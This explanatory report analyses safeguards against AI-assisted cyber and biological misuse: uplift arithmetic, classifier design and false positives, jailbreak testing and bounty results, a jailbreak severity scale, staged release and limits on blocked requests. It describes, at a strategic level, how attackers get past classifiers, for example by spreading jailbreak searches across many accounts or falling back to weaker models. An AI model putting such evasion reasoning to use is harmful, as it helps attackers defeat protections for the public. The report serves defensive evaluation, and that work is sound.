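Suppose a project needs 50 requests and takes 200 hours without safeguards, and a novice who finishes has a 10% chance of causing the harm. If evading the safeguards adds ten hours per request, the project takes 700 hours. Suppose also that 100 novices start each year, of whom 40 would spend 200 hours but only five would spend 700. The safeguards then reduce the expected number who cause the harm from four a year to one every two years. Clymer and colleagues describe their own version as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, so it is mainly useful for showing which inputs matter.

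### What a higher success rate does to the case

The success rate per attempt, p, affects this model mainly through the number of requests. In the main evaluation, an answer gets full marks if it is as helpful as the answer without safeguards, even if both are wrong. A novice who needs m working answers therefore needs about m/p answered requests. Five working answers take about 50 answered requests if each answer works 10% of the time, but only five if a later AI model's answers always work.

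The table continues the example on the assumptions that time falls in proportion to the number of requests, and that 70 of the 100 novices would spend 20 hours and 60 would spend 70 hours. Evading the safeguards still takes ten hours per request.

| | Requests | Hours without safeguards | Successes per year | Hours with safeguards | Successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 10% | 50 | 200 | 4 | 700 | 0.5 |
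| p = 100% | 5 | 20 | 7 | 70 | 6 |

The same safeguards prevent seven of every eight successes with the first model and one of every seven with the second. Bans may lose even more of their effect. If a novice gets all five answers before the first ban, the 20-hour penalty never applies, however hard accounts are to replace.

The loss would be smaller if most of the evasion time went into finding a first method that works. If finding it took 450 hours and each request then took one, a project with 50 requests would need 500 hours of evasion and a project with five would still need 455. A developer who expects retries to become rare should therefore look closely at the start of the evasion curve, which shows the time needed for the first few answers. An average per request doesn't show how much of the time went into the first answer.

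Clymer and colleagues don't forecast stronger models, so using pass@k to estimate a later model's success rate and entering that rate into their uplift model is an inference beyond their work. However, the way their case depends on time shows what would fail first.

The hypothetical developer keeps testing after release and promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month, by improving safeguards or restricting access. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens if a method that defeats all the safeguards suddenly appears. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because projects take a long time even with an unrestricted assistant.

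When retries are no longer needed, the claim that the model's forecast safely bounds the risk over the coming month fails. In the table's second row, a novice with an unrestricted assistant needs only 20 hours, so the first successes could come within days. The developer could keep its promise to act within a month and still be too late. The assumption that no project succeeds in under two weeks would also fail. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their case is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem.

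A developer can run this simulation before releasing a stronger model, using the higher success rate from repeated sampling. If the risk would cross the threshold after two weeks, the developer has to be able to respond sooner than that. If it would cross within hours, even a very fast response after the safeguards fail is unlikely to be enough.

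## Which safeguards can stop a first attempt?

If a model usually succeeds on its first attempt, a safeguard has to take effect before that attempt produces anything useful. An identity check can keep the attacker out, a classifier can block the request, and a staged release gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can use the model to find them.

A quota doesn't change s, the chance that the safeguards let a request through, or p, the chance that the model then succeeds. Classifiers lower s, but they have to lower it a lot to offset the higher p of better models. On the Firefox test, p rose from 0.8% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 98% with Claude Mythos 5.1. To bring the chance of success on one attempt back down to 0.8%, a classifier would have to block about 99.2% of an attacker's requests to Mythos 5.1.

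### How classifiers block a request

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but adds classifiers for requests related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation. When a classifier flags a request, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user.

The cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1, the September version, work in two stages. A *probe*, which reads the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The outputs of the probe and the second model together determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this classifier on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its automated testers, with extra weight on long agent tasks because those make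 widespread abuse possible.

The classifiers distinguish four categories of use. The table shows how Anthropic intended Fable 5 to treat each one.

| Category | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
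| Low-risk dual use | Listing an organisation's public servers, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, investigating incidents | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic has since moved one of these boundaries. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for flaws but still blocks searches of compiled programs, the form in which companies ship software. Defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program.

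In tests by one of Anthropic's outside partners, Fable 5 complied with none of the single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits or avoiding detection, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known methods for getting past safeguards. This kind of result is the most relevant to a first attempt, but a determined attacker would also try unpublished methods.

A blocked attacker can still use Opus 4.8, which has less robust safeguards. Opus 4.8 solved about three-quarters of the Cybench hacking challenges in tests by Kassianik and colleagues, so the fallback doesn't prevent everything an attacker might want to do. It mainly removes Fable's advantage over the older model. If Opus 4.8 succeeds at a task only occasionally, the attacker needs many attempts again, and a quota regains some of its effect.

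### What the safety margin costs

No classifier separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, so Anthropic also blocks requests that are probably harmless but don't look clearly safe. It calls this range of requests the *safety margin*. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also makes some *jailbreaks*, or methods of getting past a model's safeguards, less useful. If a jailbreak gets only slightly more requests past the classifiers, the extra requests fall within the margin and are probably harmless.

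Soon after Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers found a method that led it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and applied export controls on June 12, three days after the release. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on June 26, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

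Anthropic argues that the method only unlocked behavior within the safety margin. It found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. The company has an interest in calling the jailbreak minor, but the comparison with weaker models is good evidence that attackers gained little. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

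At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, this figure includes correct blocks, so it puts an upper bound on the total disruption but doesn't measure the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the classifiers block.

An average over all sessions also understates the effect on specialists. If 4% of sessions concerned security and the classifiers interrupted every one, the average interruption rate would be only 4%, but the model would be nearly useless for security work. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US reported far more blocks on legitimate security prompts than the 5% figure suggested. Routine terms such as "CVE", the standard label for a published flaw, often triggered the fallback.

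Biologists lost even more, because Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why harmless and harmful work are hard to separate. For example, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. In August, rewritten rules cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by allowing health and educational questions. Fable still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so professional researchers gained little.

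Help Net Security reports that blocks fell again with Fable 5.2, released in November. In early testing, it produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with reductions of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, some of the earlier blocks came from imprecise classifiers and were not needed for protection.

### How long the safeguards withstand expert testing

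Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the most detailed published test, a public challenge in which testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. Those four spent an estimated 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33.

The challenge was meant to find *universal jailbreaks*, which work on most harmful questions in a field. 339 people got past the classifiers once, but only four did so on all eight questions. Anthropic expected weapons developers to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and the drop is reassuring against attackers like that. If an attacker needs only one answer, the 339 matter more. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker when a small amount of guidance is enough.

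The testers also had an advantage over real attackers, because Anthropic graded their answers and gave them feedback. They needed at least 40 rounds of feedback on the sixth question. The classifiers were earlier versions that Anthropic never deployed, so the times don't directly apply to any product.

Getting past a safeguard can also make the model's answers worse. Anthropic split 24 novices into three equal groups and asked them to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. People who used a safeguarded model with a known jailbreak did no better than people with only internet search, while people with an unrestricted model did significantly better. The jailbreak had apparently removed most of the model's usefulness. The study tested only one jailbreak, with eight people per group, and Anthropic warns against assuming that jailbreaks always have this effect.

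By late 2025, the strength of safeguards varied greatly between systems and types of misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that testers at AISI had broken every leading system they tried, though the time needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Breaking safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies found little relation between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, so a more capable model will not be better protected unless its developer works on the safeguards.

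Tests in 2026 lasted much longer without finding a universal jailbreak. The US think tank CNAS (2026) reports that testers found only narrower jailbreaks in an Anthropic system in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. Before Fable 5's launch, outside researchers in a bounty programme searched for more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak either. If each hour had the same chance of success, 1,000 hours without a discovery would suggest that finding one takes at least 330 hours on average, compared with 50 hours for the four successful testers in 2025.

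That calculation probably makes the safeguards look stronger than they are, because a thousand hours spread over many people is not the same as a thousand hours from one expert who keeps learning. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief test. Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic rejected the claim. As of September, Anthropic had found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1.

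### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the dispute over Amazon's report, Anthropic and several partners drafted a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic bases the level on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
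- *Breadth* is the number of different targets and tasks for which it works.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily attackers can obtain the method.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which graders can raise but not lower. If capability gain is zero, the result is CJS-0 whatever the other scores would have been.

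In the draft, a more reliable model raises the score for capability gain even if its safeguards are just as strong. The draft lowers the score when a jailbroken model produces many answers and only an expert can tell which ones work, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise. That deduction disappears when nearly every answer works. An early version also scored ease of weaponization low for jailbreaks that required many retries and high for those that worked on the first or second try.

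Suppose a jailbreak gets just one request through before the provider fixes it. On the Firefox test, that request would almost certainly have failed with Opus 4.6 and almost certainly have produced a working exploit with Mythos 5.1.

The breadth axis fits such cases less well. A jailbreak that works on only one software flaw scores zero for breadth, though one flaw may be enough to break into a hospital. Anthropic's draft lets graders raise the level if, for example, a narrow or unreliable method reveals a critical flaw in widely used software. The level then depends on the graders' judgement. This may be unavoidable, but it weakens the case for a common scale.

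Capability gain also falls as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw first would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would provide no capability gain.

### Staged release and Project Glasswing

A developer can also give a new model to defenders first. If defenders fix a flaw before attackers get similar abilities, even a perfectly reliable model can't exploit it. Fixing even just the easiest flaws helps, as the Firefox test showed.

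Anthropic started Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, giving Mythos Preview to the Linux Foundation and to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft instead of releasing the model publicly (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month or so. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

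Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By May 22, reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical.

Fixing the flaws was much slower. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75, or 14%. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average. Anthropic said the total was low partly because it was still early in the 90 days its policy normally allows before a flaw becomes public, and that it had probably missed some fixes.

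In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the small number of fixes suspicious and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. He also disputed the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking how much safer the software has become. The later survey of Glasswing partners was incomplete and did not settle the question.

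Only nine weeks passed between the start of Glasswing and Fable 5's public release, less than the usual 90 days for fixing a single flaw. Defenders' head start therefore also depended on Fable's classifiers, which delay attackers while defenders install fixes.

Anthropic has continued to divide access in this way, offering Fable 5.2 to everyone and direct access to Mythos 5.2 only to approved organisations (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Business customers without that approval can still get some of Mythos 5.2's defensive value through Claude Security, a product that uses the model to scan their code for flaws.

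### When similar models lack these controls

In May, Anthropic warned that other companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. If one of them released such a model without strong safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software far more cheaply. An attacker would then have no reason to spend hundreds of hours getting past Fable's classifiers.

On the CJS scale, a jailbreak's capability gain would fall to zero for any task that the unguarded model could do equally well. A zero would mean that the remaining providers' safeguards no longer prevented attacks, not that the attacks had become less dangerous. Defenders who used those providers would still face false positives.

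Davies reported that the safeguards on downloadable models were 15 times easier to defeat than those on closed systems. Once someone has downloaded a model, nobody can ban them from using it or withdraw their copy. AISI found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If that gap holds, a downloadable model that matches September's GPT-6 Astra at hacking would appear between January and April 2027.

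That gives defenders a few months to use the restricted models. Fixes they install in that time will keep working afterwards, as will monitoring and access controls on their own networks. The classifiers will not stop attacks on flaws that volunteer maintainers still haven't fixed when the downloadable model arrives.

### How attempt limits support the other safeguards

A rate limit can slow an attacker's search for a way past the safeguards, even when the model needs only one attempt at the harmful task. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of an attacker's requests and each try is independent. The attacker has about a 10% chance of getting at least one request through in ten tries, and about a 63% chance in 100. Even a classifier this accurate may therefore need to be combined with a limit on attempts.

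Ordinary rate limits are far too loose to provide that help. Even at 50 requests a minute, a program would need less than three days to match the number of tries in the 1,700-hour test. The human testers were limited by their ideas and working time, not by the rate limit.

A limit on *blocked* requests would suit the problem better. If a provider suspended each account after ten blocks, 198,000 blocked requests would use up 19,800 accounts, about as many as the large reseller described earlier ran at once. Allowed requests would not count toward the limit, so most customers could keep their normal quotas.

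Honest customers also trigger blocks, especially those in security or biology. A limit of ten would seriously disrupt a defender whose routine work triggers the classifier every day. Providers could set a higher limit for verified customers and review an account before suspending it. More precise classifiers would also help, because fewer false positives make each block better evidence of misuse. If Fable 5.2 really blocks 55% less while remaining as robust, Anthropic could set a tighter limit without affecting a larger number of honest users.

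A slower search gives the provider time to change the safeguards before the attacker succeeds. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, training a classifier on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it took one to two hours, although deployment could take days. The same update raised false positives from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of difficult biology questions, so frequent fixes can block more harmless requests unless the developer also trains the classifier to recognise them.

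Anthropic does not expect to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make finding one slow and difficult enough that it can detect the attacker before large-scale use. It keeps traffic from its strongest models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. But for a harm that needs only one success, the provider has to detect the attacker while they are still searching for a jailbreak.

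Suppose finding a jailbreak takes 1,000 blocked requests, and the provider allows each account 20 blocks a week. An attacker with ten accounts would need five weeks, and a provider that retrains its classifiers every two weeks could update them twice in that time. An attacker with 50 accounts could finish in the first week, before the provider retrained them. The limit on blocked requests therefore works only if the provider also makes it hard to get 50 accounts.
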